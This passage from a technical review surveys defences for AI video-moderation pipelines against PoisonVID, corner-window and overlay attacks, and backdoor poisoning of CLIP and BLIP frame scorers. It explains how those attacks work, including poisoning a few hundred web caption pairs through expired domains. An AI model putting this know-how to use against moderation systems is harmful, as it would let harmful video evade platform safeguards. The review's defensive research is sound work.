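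TTC first adds noise and measures how far the output moves relative to its size. If it moves by 20% or more, TTC treats the image as clean and stops. Otherwise it searches for a small change δ that moves the output as far as possible from where it started:

δ = arg max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

Here x is the image, f is CLIP's image encoder, and δ can change each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels. The method needs neither training nor the correct label.

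Over 16 datasets, TTC raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 3% to 39% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 1 level, and from almost zero to 21% when the limit was 4. PoisonVID's limit is 8. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points in the first setting and 5.5 in the second, where TTC takes more steps. The loss was much larger on some datasets. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 60% to 49% in the first setting and to 34% in the second. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which compares several such defences, also found a large loss on ImageNet, from 68% to 55%.

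The attackers in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not that TTC was in use. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker who knew about TTC could include the counterattack in their calculations, but they report no results for such an attack.

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, point out that TTC moves the output away from its starting point but doesn't guarantee that it moves towards the right answer. They measured its running time at 20.7 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 3.6 for undefended CLIP. At that rate, 120 candidate frames would take about 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough for many platforms.

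Su and Balogh's own method, ATAC, compares CLIP's output for an image with its outputs for flipped and rotated copies. If the differences all point the same way, it corrects the output along that direction. On 13 datasets, ATAC reached 81% accuracy under attack, compared with 20% for TTC. Its accuracy on clean images averaged only about 60%, although a defence shouldn't do better on attacked images than on clean ones. Su and Balogh explain that ATAC exploits a flaw in common attacks, which push an image directly away from its correct label and so reveal where that label lies. They report that ATAC still beats other methods when the attack lacks this flaw. PoisonVID also pushes frames away from a correct description, so a similar correction might work against it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

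The published version of TTC would do little against PoisonVID, because it works on CLIP, while PoisonVID's alteration targets BLIP and hardly changes CLIP's output. A defender would have to adapt TTC to BLIP. It is also unknown whether PoisonVID's frames show false stability, because they all share one pattern, whereas the attacks on CLIP were computed separately for each image. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends the idea to several views of each image.

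### Retraining the scorer

The other option is to make the scorer itself harder to fool. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, do this with a method called FARE, which retrains CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. For each training image x, it finds the altered version z that moves the encoder's output furthest, then adjusts the encoder to reduce

L = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

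where φ is the encoder being trained and φ₀ is the original. The new encoder learns to give an altered image nearly the same output that the original gave the clean one. The researchers prove that if the two encoders' outputs stay close, so do the similarities between images and text, which are what a CLIP-based sampler uses as relevance scores. Training takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally, and the retrained encoder is no slower to run.

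They trained two versions, for pixel changes of up to 2 and up to 4 levels. These are average accuracies over 13 datasets, in percent:

| Encoder | Clean images | Changes of up to 2 | Changes of up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained for 2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| FARE, trained for 4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

The attacks used the retrained encoder's own gradients, so these figures already account for an attacker who knows about the defence. That makes them more trustworthy than any in the PoisonVID comparison. However, the stronger version loses 12 points of clean accuracy and still fails on most attacked images at half of PoisonVID's limit.

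The results also depend heavily on how the encoder is trained. When Xing and colleagues trained a smaller CLIP model with FARE on a smaller image collection, clean accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, and accuracy under attack was only 20% even with changes of 1 level. Adding TTC raised accuracy under attack to 34%.

FARE does much better against an attacker who doesn't know the encoder, as in PoisonVID's tests. Schlarmann and colleagues took images altered, again by at most 4 levels, to fool the vision-language model LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder. On a standard measure of caption quality, LLaVA scored 3 on these images with the original encoder and 116 with the milder FARE encoder, about the same as it scored on clean images with the original encoder.

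A sampler may tolerate the loss of clean accuracy better than these averages suggest, since it has to recognise a fight but not the model of a car. A platform could easily put FARE's retrained encoder into DKS, which already uses CLIP, but DKS is the sampler whose score had the least influence on which harmful frames survived. AKS depends on its score much more, but it uses BLIP, so someone would first have to retrain BLIP in a similar way and check that it still ranks ordinary frames well.

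## Eleven purification methods applied after frame selection

Cleaning the 32 frames that a sampler keeps takes much less computation than cleaning every candidate frame, so a platform might prefer to put its defence after frame selection. Zhu and colleagues tested this arrangement in a September 2026 preprint, using their DEFTEVAL evaluation framework. On average, the eleven methods they tested recovered about 4% of the harmful videos that the models had missed. This figure may overstate the benefit, because the study included no harmless videos.

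### The design of DEFTEVAL

The study crosses five VideoLLMs, eleven defences, five attacks and three kinds of harmful content (violence, crime and pornography), giving 825 combinations with 100 attacked videos each. Three of the attacks work by omission: PoisonVID against the AKS sampler, PoisonVID against FRAG, and plain four-second replacement. The other two, the corner window and the transparent overlay, put harmful content in every frame and rely on suppression. Each model received 32 frames and a fixed question for each category, and generated its answer deterministically.

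Zhu and colleagues used only videos that the undefended model had missed. The detection rate without a defence is therefore zero in every combination, and a weak attack can't inflate a defence's results.

They chose defences that had public code and didn't require retraining the VideoLLM, which ruled out FARE. The eleven methods belong to five families:

| Family | Methods | What they do |
|---|---|---|
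| Reconstruction | ComDefend, DiffPure, Quilting, SuperRes | Rebuild each frame with a compression network, a diffusion model, small clean patches or a network that raises the resolution |
| Compression and denoising | ICC, PIXD, TVM | Re-encode or smooth each frame to remove fine detail |
| Random resizing and padding | RAND | Rescale and shift each frame so that a finely tuned pattern no longer lines up |
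| Patch removal | LGS, PAD | Find a suspicious region and smooth or suppress it |
| Video purification | VideoPure | Clean all 32 frames together with a video diffusion model |

### What the defences recovered

The average harmful detection rate was 4.9% under the omission attacks and 3.0% under the suppression attacks. Averaging the paper's full results for each attack gives approximately:

| Attack | Mechanism | Harmful detection rate |
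|---|---|---|
| PoisonVID against FRAG | Omission | 8% |
| PoisonVID against AKS | Omission | 4% |
| Four-second replacement | Omission | 3% |
| Corner window | Suppression | 4% |
| Transparent overlay | Suppression | 2% |

Zhu and colleagues write that the defences were least effective against PoisonVID, but in their results the version aimed at FRAG was the easiest to recover from.

Detection was higher when most of the evidence was missing, probably because a harmful frame that fills the whole picture is easier to recognise than a small window or a faint overlay, even one that appears 32 times. The sampler rarely omits every harmful frame and often keeps one or two.

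The choice of model affected detection much more than the choice of defence. In an analysis of variance across the 825 results, the model explained 25.4% of the variation, the content category 9.4%, the attack 7.9% and the defence 3.1%. Detection averaged 8.2% for LLaVA-Video-32B, 7.9% for VideoLLaMA3, 2.4% for LLaVA-Video-7B, 2.0% for ShareGPT4Video and 0.1% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. Cleaning the input can't do much for a model that almost always answers "no". Average detection by defence ranged from about 2% for SuperRes to about 6% for ComDefend.

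Zhu and colleagues conclude that the choice of defence matters least in the evaluation. This is true on average but may mislead someone who has already chosen a model. The four factors leave 54.2% of the variance unexplained, and with 100 videos per combination, chance should account for only about 8% of the total variance. Most of the rest must come from particular combinations working unusually well or badly. For example, when LLaVA-Video-32B received pornographic clips in a corner window, PAD recovered 42% of them and SuperRes 5%.

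All ten of the highest detection rates were for pornography. Zhu and colleagues explain that a single frame is often enough to identify pornography, while violence and crime may depend on the order of events. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), a study of filters for AI-generated video, gives some support for this. People blocked only 5.4% of single frames from clips whose harm comes from the sequence, about the same as the 4.6% they blocked from control clips. But when they watched whole clips that an automated judge had labelled harmful, most viewers wanted to block the clip in 87% of cases.

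The scoring may also inflate the detection rate for pornography. Zhu and colleagues count a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" as a detection, and models may well refuse more often when a question mentions pornography. They don't report how many of the detections were refusals.

### Nothing to remove, or nothing left to clean

Under omission, a defence applied after selection can't recover the frames that the sampler left out. It could in principle help against suppression, where all 32 frames contain the harmful content, by making that content clearer.

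These methods were built to find and remove an attacker's alteration to an otherwise normal picture. A harmful clip in a small corner window is itself a normal picture, so there is no alteration to remove. When two scenes are blended, a purifier also has no way to identify the fainter one as the one that matters.

The model compresses each frame after purification. A window one-fifth of the frame's height and width covers about 8 of the 196 tokens in a 14 × 14 grid. After the usual averaging of neighbouring tokens, about 2 of 49 remain to represent the whole scene in the window. In the AAAI study, Cao and colleagues compare this averaging to a low-pass filter, which removes abrupt local changes. A small window in an otherwise smooth corner is such a change. Many purifiers also smooth the picture, so they may worsen this loss of detail.

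Cao and colleagues varied the overlay's opacity and found little effect on how often the models missed it, so faintness may not be the main reason for the misses.

The paper's reasoning doesn't quite match its tests on PoisonVID. Zhu and colleagues define their threat model as attacks that don't rely on small, bounded pixel changes, and argue that purifiers fail because the harmful frames contain no such changes. PoisonVID does rely on one, however, so a purifier has something to remove. But it removes the pattern only after the sampler has used the lowered score. Moving the eleven methods ahead of the sampler might therefore help against PoisonVID, but it would do little against replacement, corner windows or overlays, because those attacks don't make such changes to the harmful clip.

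### Whether the harmful signal became stronger

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the defences made harmful content easier to recognise. They ran the 32 frames through SigLIP, an image encoder, before and after each defence, and measured how closely the frames matched text descriptions of the harmful category.

Omission and suppression needed different measures. Under omission, about one sampled frame shows the clip, so the measure was how far the best-matching frame stood out from the median frame of the same video. Under suppression, every frame contains the clip, so there is no frame without it for comparison. The measure was instead the change in similarity to the correct category minus the change for the two wrong categories, so that a general shift in the encoder's output would cancel out.

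The defences strengthened the signal in only two cases, by 1.3% with ComDefend under omission and by 0.1% with LGS under suppression. Several methods weakened it substantially under suppression, by 18% with DiffPure, 25% with Quilting and 29% with VideoPure.

With PAD, the signal fell by only 4% under suppression, and detection rates against corner windows were among the best. This is mildly surprising because of how PAD finds patches. According to *PAD* (2024), the method uses two signs: a region's content doesn't belong with its surroundings, and its image statistics differ from theirs. Both describe a corner window rather well, so PAD might have been expected to delete the evidence.

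The embedding test also casts doubt on the detection rates. VideoPure weakened the signal most, yet it detected about 3.7% of the suppression videos, slightly more than average. SuperRes left the signal almost unchanged and detected about 1%. If detections came from restoring harmful content, SuperRes should have detected more than VideoPure. Some detections probably came from disturbing the input enough to change a borderline answer.

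### Why VideoPure did no better

VideoPure, the only one of the eleven methods designed for video, had an average detection rate of 3.4%, compared with 4.2% for the ten image methods. Its rates also varied more between categories. It detected 7.3% of the pornographic videos but only 1.6% of those showing crime and 1.4% of those showing violence, the two categories where one might expect a video method to do best.

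Zhu and colleagues attribute VideoPure's poor results to the sparse frames. Like AdvIT, VideoPure relies on motion between neighbouring frames, and its motion estimates are meaningless when the selected frames are several seconds apart.

Bad motion estimates may explain only part of the damage, because two other parts of VideoPure are also designed for continuous clips. The method copies the first frame's predicted noise to all the others, which makes sense when the frames are nearly identical but not when they show different scenes. Its diffusion model generates continuous video, so it may alter 32 unrelated pictures to form a single scene. Either could explain the large loss of signal in the embedding test. Running VideoPure on the same frames with the motion term switched off would show how much of the damage comes from the motion estimates.

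### Turning off token compression

If compression loses the harmful content, turning it off should raise detection. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the corner-window and overlay attacks, using DiffPure and PAD, the two defences they considered strongest against them. They removed the step that averages blocks of four tokens in the three LLaVA models and disabled VideoLLaMA3's compression. ShareGPT4Video tiles all 32 frames into one large picture, so they divided that picture more finely, using a 4 × 4 grid instead of 2 × 2.

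Overall detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. Combining the paper's main results with the reported changes gives these rates by category, in percent:

| Category | With compression | Without compression |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 9.7 | 20.8 |
| Crime | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| Violence | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| All | 4.8 | 11.0 |

This is the most useful result in the study, because changing one step of the model improved detection more than any choice among the eleven defences. But the gain was very uneven. VideoLLaMA3's detection of pornography rose by 28 percentage points, and LLaVA-Video-32B's detection rose by 17 points on crime and 15 on pornography. Those three gains account for almost two-thirds of the total improvement. VideoLLaMA3 got worse on violence, falling by 4 points to detect almost no violent content.

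Zhu and colleagues note that detection of pornography improved most, as they would expect if compression mainly destroys detail within frames. But detection of crime roughly tripled even though the models received no additional frames, so at least some of the missing evidence must have been visible in single frames.

They also say that LLaVA-Video-7B and ShareGPT4Video barely improved because their internal representations contain no usable harmful signal. This is doubtful for LLaVA-Video-7B. In the AAAI study, its vision encoder alone recognised harmful videos much better than the full model did, so the encoder's output contained a usable signal. More likely, the language model ignores the signal even when compression leaves it intact. Their explanation also doesn't fit LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which had the lowest detection rate of all but gained about twice as much as either of the other two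 models.

The test had no condition with compression off and no defence applied, so it can't show whether DiffPure and PAD added anything to the effect of turning off compression. The model might do better without DiffPure, given how much it weakened the signal under suppression.

Turning off compression also takes much more compute. The language model would receive four times as many visual tokens, so the part of its work that grows with the square of the token count would increase about sixteenfold.

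### Missing controls

The study's largest weakness is that it did not measure false alarms. A purifier that made a model report harmful content in everything would score well, and the published figures can't distinguish this from better recognition. The compression test has the same weakness, and the researchers ran its models outside their normal configuration, which could make them more likely to answer "yes" to anything. As a precaution, Zhu and colleagues counted a "yes" as a miss if the model explicitly described something other than the harmful content, but they still counted a "yes" with no description as a detection.

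Their choice of videos adds to the problem. They argue that any detection must be due to the defence, since the undefended model detects none of these videos. This is right in a narrow sense, but it also means that a defence can only improve the result. Moving every frame by one pixel would probably change a few borderline answers too. Including a trivial edit like that as a twelfth "defence" would show how much of the 4% is recovery and how much is noise. The study should also have included harmful videos that the undefended model caught, since purification could make it miss some of them.

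It is unclear whether purification works better before or after frame sampling. In the PoisonVID study, Cao and colleagues applied ComDefend before sampling and lowered the attack's success rate on LLaVA-Video-7B from 93.2% to 87.3%, which recovers about 6% of the missed videos. Zhu and colleagues applied it after sampling and recovered about 13% of PoisonVID videos with the same model, even though the sampler had already discarded most of the clip. The two results are hard to compare because Cao and colleagues used a different sampler, DKS, and their success rate counts videos lost as well as videos gained. They also tested shrinking the uploaded video, which roughly halved PoisonVID's success against AKS and is better evidence for acting before selection. Nobody seems to have run the same purifier before and after the same sampler, which would settle the question.

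The results also appear to contain a copying error. For LLaVA-Video-7B, the figures for DiffPure and PAD are identical in all 15 combinations of attack and category, including a distinctive 6%, 5% and 15% for PoisonVID against FRAG. The two methods work in completely different ways, so a coincidence is very unlikely. The apparent error affects fewer than 2% of the results and hardly changes the overall averages, but the compression test also uses these two defences. A smaller error is that the text reports 120 combinations of defence, attack and category for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, while the design implies 165.

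False alarms, refusals and random flips would all inflate the detection rates, which are already very low, so correcting for them wouldn't make the defences look better. The attackers also didn't adapt to the defences, so the rates would presumably be no higher against a better-informed attacker. Comparisons between defences are less reliable, because these effects could easily produce differences of two or three points.

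### Guaranteeing coverage and rechecking

Zhu and colleagues propose four directions for better defences but built none of them. They want samplers guaranteed to cover the whole video regardless of relevance scores, compression that preserves small and faint content, models that give visual evidence more weight relative to text, and a check that detects when sampling or compression has probably discarded something important.

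Jittered sampling already guarantees a form of coverage, but only for clips that are long compared with the gaps between frames. Coverage alone also wouldn't stop a corner window or an overlay, because these appear in every frame. In the AAAI study, Cao and colleagues made the same suggestion about weighting visual evidence, but they didn't test it.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) offers a possible template for the check. It monitors AI-generated video with a lightweight guard that triggers a more accurate video language model when needed. Without any defence, an average of 46 of the 81 frames in a stream were harmful. Running the accurate model throughout reduced this average to 0.9, and running it only when the guard triggered it reduced the average to 2.4 with a fifteenth of the compute. Sequential actions were again the hardest category and pornography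 the easiest. However, an uploader could try to fool the guard the way PoisonVID fools a relevance scorer, so the guard and the scorer shouldn't use the same model.

### Compression that keeps small content

Most token compression aims to save computation without lowering scores on standard video benchmarks, but those scores are a poor measure of whether small content survives. In *KiToke* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026), LLaVA-OneVision kept 98.3% of its average accuracy on four benchmarks after three-quarters of its visual tokens were removed at random. It kept 69.4% with no visual tokens, because many questions can be answered by guessing or from the text. A harmful clip in a corner of the frame could therefore disappear without affecting the score.

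KiToke itself is one of the more promising methods for this purpose, because it gives rare content a larger share of the tokens. It measures how crowded the neighbourhood of each token is by adding up its similarity to every token in the video:

Dᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / α)

Here xᵢ is the token and α sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. KiToke then samples tokens with weights proportional to 1/Dᵢ and merges the rest into similar tokens that it kept. If the tokens fall into clearly separate groups, each group gets about the same total weight, however many tokens it contains.

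If one of 32 frames shows a fight, it supplies 196 of the 6,272 tokens, and a random 10% sample would keep about 20 of them. If the video consisted of ten distinct groups and the fight were one of them, KiToke would keep about 63. Real videos don't divide so neatly, but KiToke should still keep more of the fight than random sampling would. A corner window should benefit too if its content looks different from the rest of the picture. A transparent overlay probably wouldn't, because it blends into every token instead of forming its own group.

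KiToke kept 98.5% of the original accuracy with 10% of the tokens and 89.2% with 1%. The model keeps 69.4% without any visual tokens, so KiToke preserved about 95% and 65% of the accuracy that the video adds. Nobody appears to have tested KiToke on hidden harmful content. A natural next step would be to repeat Zhu and colleagues' compression test with KiToke on both harmful and harmless videos.

*FLoC* (2025) chooses tokens that together represent the whole video. With only one token in 32 kept, it preserved small objects needed to answer the question, such as a water bottle on a white table, while the other methods tested mostly lost them. But this evidence comes from four examples. In the KiToke tests, FLoC did slightly worse than random selection when only 1% of the tokens remained.

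Using the question to decide which tokens to keep isn't a reliable alternative for small objects. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) describes a pruning method that takes the question into account. Asked about a kitchen scene, the pruned model answered "none", while the full model correctly reported bananas in a small area under a microwave. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify a related cause in *Evading Visual Aphasia*. Tokens that receive little attention in early layers can become essential later for recognising secondary objects, so pruning them early is risky.

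Which tokens a compressor keeps may matter as much as how many it keeps. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took attacked images that a model misread only after compression and exchanged a few kept tokens for discarded ones, leaving the total unchanged. Random swaps corrected 17% of the errors, and swaps guided by the right answer corrected 42%. A real compressor doesn't have the right answer, but the gap shows how much choosing better tokens could help.

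Methods described as improving safety or robustness may not suit a moderator. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, found that most pruning makes models less safe, and proposed a remedy that restores discarded benign tokens and moves attention away from malicious ones. This suits a chatbot that should resist a malicious image, but a moderator needs the model to pay more attention to the harmful part. Compression can also help against altered pixels. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) reports a pruning rule that made a model more robust even to an attack designed for compressed models. A platform that turned off compression to find hidden clips might therefore become more exposed to pixel attacks, and would need to test its defenses against both hidden clips and pixel attacks.

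## When the frame-scoring model was poisoned in training

PoisonVID fools an unmodified scorer, but an attacker can also tamper with the scorer itself. Public scorers such as CLIP and BLIP learn from image-caption pairs collected from the web, and someone who adds false pairs to that collection can plant a backdoor. A small pattern in a frame may then be enough to change its score, so an uploader who knows this trigger doesn't have to compute an alteration for each clip.

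### How false captions plant a backdoor

CLIP's training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched images and captions apart. If a few hundred training images share a small trigger pattern and all have captions about bananas, the image encoder learns to associate the pattern with bananas. Any image with that trigger gets a vector close to that of the text "a photo of a banana", whatever else the image shows.

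Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (ICLR 2022), backdoored CLIP models by poisoning only 300 of their three million training image-caption pairs (0.01%). The models gave the attacker's chosen label, one of 1,000, to about half the images containing the trigger. The trigger covered less than 1% of each image, and accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall measurably. The attack worked about as well when the 300 poisoned pairs were among only 50,000, so the number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share of the training data.

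Later attacks needed even fewer poisoned pairs. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, reached a 95% success rate with 75 in three million. An attacker could realistically get them into a dataset, because many web datasets are only lists of links. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that an attacker can buy an expired domain and change the images behind its links.

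### What a trigger could do to a ranking

An attacker could use a trigger to push a harmful frame out of the selection. If the trigger is tied to beaches, adding it to a frame of a fight makes the frame score higher as a beach and lower as a fight. If the trigger is tied to fighting, the attacker could instead add it to harmless frames, so that they fill the frame budget and displace the real fight. DKS's penalty for similar frames may make this second attack harder, because Carlini and Terzis found that images with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78 to each other, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images.

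None of the defence studies discussed here tested frame selection. Their evidence comes from image classification and retrieval, where the attacker usually has to make the target the best match. A sampler's ranking can change with less. The frame only has to fall below the cut-off, the lowest score that still earns a place. Suppose the cut-off for a question about fighting is 0.22:

| State of the frame | Score for "a fight" | Score for "a beach" | Classifier's answer | Sampler's decision |
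|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.29 | 0.15 | Fight | Keep |
| Trigger, after a partly effective defence | 0.21 | 0.19 | Fight | Drop |
| Trigger, no defence | 0.10 | 0.32 | Beach | Drop |

A low attack success rate in classification doesn't guarantee a safe ranking. In the middle row, a classification test would count the defence as a success, but the sampler still drops the frame. The fight frame could also lose most of its score and still keep its place if the rest of the video scores close to zero.

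### Filtering the training pairs

Whoever trains the scorer can try to remove the poisoned pairs first. Huang and colleagues found that CLIP places triggered images far from everything else. At low poisoning rates, a random batch of 2,048 images rarely contains two of them, so even a triggered image's nearest neighbours are distant. The method trains a model on the untrusted data and then scores each image q by how isolated it is. One version of the score is

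SLOF(q) = (1/k) × Σ d(q) / d(o)

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of q, and d is the distance from a point to its own k-th nearest neighbour. An ordinary image scores about 1. If d(q) is three times as large as the same distance for each of its neighbours, q scores 3.

The researchers used a refinement called DAO, which also accounts for how the data spreads out around each neighbour. They removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores from a 2.3-million-pair dataset and trained a new model on the rest. Results are in percent:

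| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100 | 0 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Faint overlaid picture | 75.9 | 0.6 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Photo filter | 78.7 | 9.6 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| Three triggers with different targets | 74.7 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

Accuracy is low throughout because the dataset is small. Adding self-supervised training, which also trains the model on images without their captions, cut the last two success rates to 0.3% or less.

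At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, removing 10% of the data discards about 1,000 clean pairs for each poisoned one. This reduces accuracy only slightly, probably because many of the outliers are junk, such as placeholders for deleted images. But a moderation scorer has to recognise rare events, and the filter may discard pictures of them as outliers too. A test on everyday objects wouldn't reveal that loss. The filtering takes 15 minutes on four A100 processors, while the first model and its replacement each take about 100 GPU-hours to train.

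Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, also use the captions. Their filter, CASCADE, predicts a text vector from each image and uses it to measure how badly the real caption fits. It treats the 100 worst mismatches as examples of poison, then checks whether the other doubtful captions resemble the captions in those examples, since poisoned captions usually share a target. To catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE had to discard an average of 5.8% of the clean ones, compared with 7.9% for DAO. This loss rose to at most 11.4% when the researchers tested attackers who knew about the filter, varied their captions and made triggered images resemble the target.

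CASCADE's statistical guarantee only loosely limits how many poisoned pairs it lets through. CASCADE compares each doubtful caption with 100 reference captions, so the strictest limit at which it can still accept anything as clean is 1 in 101. In a dataset of three million pairs with 0.5% poisoned, that would allow about 150 poisoned pairs through, twice the number that sufficed in Bansal and colleagues' test. The measured results are much better than this worst case. The guarantee also assumes that the doubtful poisoned captions resemble the reference captions, and an informed attacker would try to make them differ.

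### Fine-tuning on clean data

A platform that downloads a finished scorer can't filter the data behind it, but it can retrain the scorer on a smaller set of clean pairs. CLIP's usual training objective isn't enough. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, it left the success rate of a patch trigger at 99.8%. Their method, CleanCLIP, adds a second objective:

L = λ₁ × L_CLIP + λ₂ × L_self

L_CLIP is the usual objective. L_self pulls each image and each caption towards an altered copy of itself, so the encoders learn from images and text separately, which weakens the false link between trigger and caption. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms.

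With 100,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP lowered the success rates of four attacks from between 84% and 99.9% to between 0.1% and 11%, and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. With only 10,000 pairs, the patch trigger still worked on 53% of images. When the clean pairs came from a different collection than the original training data, accuracy fell from about 19% to 15%. The CleanCLIP paper also tested the defense on a backdoor planted in the released CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million pairs. CleanCLIP reduced the backdoor's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and the model's accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

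Later attackers designed backdoors to survive this treatment. Chen and colleagues compared several defences on nine attacks, including one of these, BadCLIP. The figures are percentages:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success, average | Attack success, BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 80.4 | 98.9 |
| CleanCLIP | 54.3 | 19.7 | 89.6 |
| CleanerCLIP | 52.7 | 6.5 | 17.9 |
| DAO filtering | 56.1 | 3.7 | 11.6 |
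| InverTune | 55.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CASCADE filtering | 58.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

CleanerCLIP, a successor to CleanCLIP, adds captions with altered details. The more targeted *InverTune* (2025) identifies which label the backdoor favours, reconstructs a trigger, and adjusts the parts of the model that respond to it.

InverTune's good results depend on correctly identifying the backdoor's target label. *GARD* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, tested it on BadVision, a backdoor whose trigger covers the whole image. InverTune identified the target as "maraca" instead of "mushroom", and the attack still succeeded 55.7% of the time. InverTune searches for a small patch, and the one it found activated the wrong label. When the researchers gave it the correct target for a modified version of BadCLIP, it removed much of that backdoor.

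Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, made the original BadCLIP still more persistent. Their backdoor succeeded on 99.98% of triggered images after CleanCLIP and 96.3% after CleanerCLIP. (The abstract claims more than 99.9% under all nineteen defences tested, which the second figure contradicts.)

The published comparisons need some caution. For three attacks, including BadCLIP, Chen et al. and Liang et al. report the same accuracy and attack success rate after CleanCLIP, to two decimal places. Training is random enough that these are unlikely to be independent measurements. The two papers disagree widely on CleanerCLIP, with a simple patch trigger succeeding on 0.5% of images in one and 39% in the other.

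For a sampler, the remaining shift in the image's vector matters as much as the success rate. Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between 500 clean images and triggered copies, on a scale where 0 means identical direction and 2 means unrelated:

| Model | Distance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.40 | – |
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 99% |
| Poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 10% |
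| Poisoned, then fine-tuned on labelled images | 0.71 | 0% |

The model in the last row never gave the attacker's label, yet the trigger moved its vectors further than it moved the CleanCLIP model's. Fine-tuning on labels changes how a model spreads out its vectors, so the distances aren't perfectly comparable. Still, a trigger can affect a model's vectors even when the attack's success rate is zero.

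Retrieval is closer to frame selection because it produces a ranked list. After CleanCLIP fine-tuning on one dataset, Liang and colleagues found that the original BadCLIP put its target first for 59% of triggered queries and in the top ten for 96%. On another dataset, a simple patch trigger put the target first for only 0.6% of queries but in the top ten for 11%. Some of those hits may be due to chance, and the paper gives no figure for an unpoisoned model to compare them with. But the top-ten rates are more relevant to a sampler that keeps 32 of 120 candidates, because a target doesn't have to rank first to be selected.

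### Spotting triggered frames during use

Many platforms can't access their scorer's training data or retrain the scorer. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) considers retrieval systems in which the defender can't even inspect the model's weights. These platforms can still check incoming frames.

*BDetCLIP* (2024) compares each image with accurate descriptions of a class and with deliberately disrupted ones. The similarity changes noticeably between the two for a clean image but less for a triggered one, because the triggered image's vector depends mainly on the trigger. The sampler already computes the frame's vector, so the extra comparisons would take little computation. A moderator with a fixed list of harmful categories could write the descriptions in advance, but a sampler that accepts any question would need new ones for each question.

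Cognitive Distillation, an older detector, shows how unreliable such signals can be. It searches for the smallest part of an image that leaves the model's output unchanged. In ordinary classifiers, this part tends to be unusually small for triggered images. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in CLIP, so they reversed the detection rule. On training images with a patch trigger, the reversed rule had an AUC of 97% with one image encoder and 8% with another, where the original rule would have reached 92%. The signal was strong in both models, but a defender without examples of triggered images wouldn't know which rule to use. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) makes a similar objection to input-level detectors that need prior knowledge of the backdoor.

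These detectors leave the model unchanged, so any loss of accuracy on clean inputs comes from false alarms. False alarms add up over a video's 120 candidate frames, as they do under an any-hit rule.

How the system handles a flagged frame therefore matters. An image classifier can reject a triggered image, but a moderator that discards a triggered frame may remove the fight from the selection, as the attacker intended. Adding flagged frames to the 32 that the VideoLLM receives would be safer. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this adds only 1.2 frames to an average clean video. If the detector flags most of a video's frames, the platform can send the video to a human reviewer.

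### Checking weights and settings

A platform should also check that it is running the scorer it meant to install. Bansal and colleagues warn that an attacker could download the public CLIP model, plant a backdoor and upload the altered file elsewhere. Their own poisoned version lost only 1.2 points of accuracy, so an ordinary quality test might not reveal the change. The platform can instead compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the expected one, since changing the file almost certainly changes the hash. It has to get the expected hash from the original publisher, because an attacker who hosts a poisoned file can publish a matching hash beside it.

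The check should cover more than the encoder weights. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) studies backdoors in tuned prompts, which are learned values that replace part of the text input. The attacker leaves both encoders unchanged, so their hashes would still match. The check should also cover preprocessing settings, including image size, cropping, colour scaling and the template that turns a question into a query, because changing any of them can change the scores.

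Checking a model's hash can't reveal a backdoor that was there before release, because the genuine file already contains it. Huang and colleagues found one that seems to have arisen by accident. Similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appeared 798 times in a widely used dataset. The researchers examined a public model trained on a larger, related dataset and recovered a pattern that made it label 98.9% of test images as the cake.

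Software that scans finished models for backdoors may not fill this gap. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) tested two scanners on ten models whose triggers were ordinary concepts, such as a clock or a mirror, instead of an added pattern. One scanner flagged one model and the other flagged none.

Ensemble scoring can limit the damage from one backdoored scorer, but only if the others don't have the same backdoor. Liang and colleagues designed poisoned image-text pairs for one version of CLIP and used them to train four other models. The backdoor succeeded on 77% to 99% of triggered images, depending on the model, including 79% for ALBEF, which has a similar design to BLIP. Scorers that use different models but were trained on the same web data could therefore all have the same backdoor.

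## Preventing hidden content from appearing when images are resized

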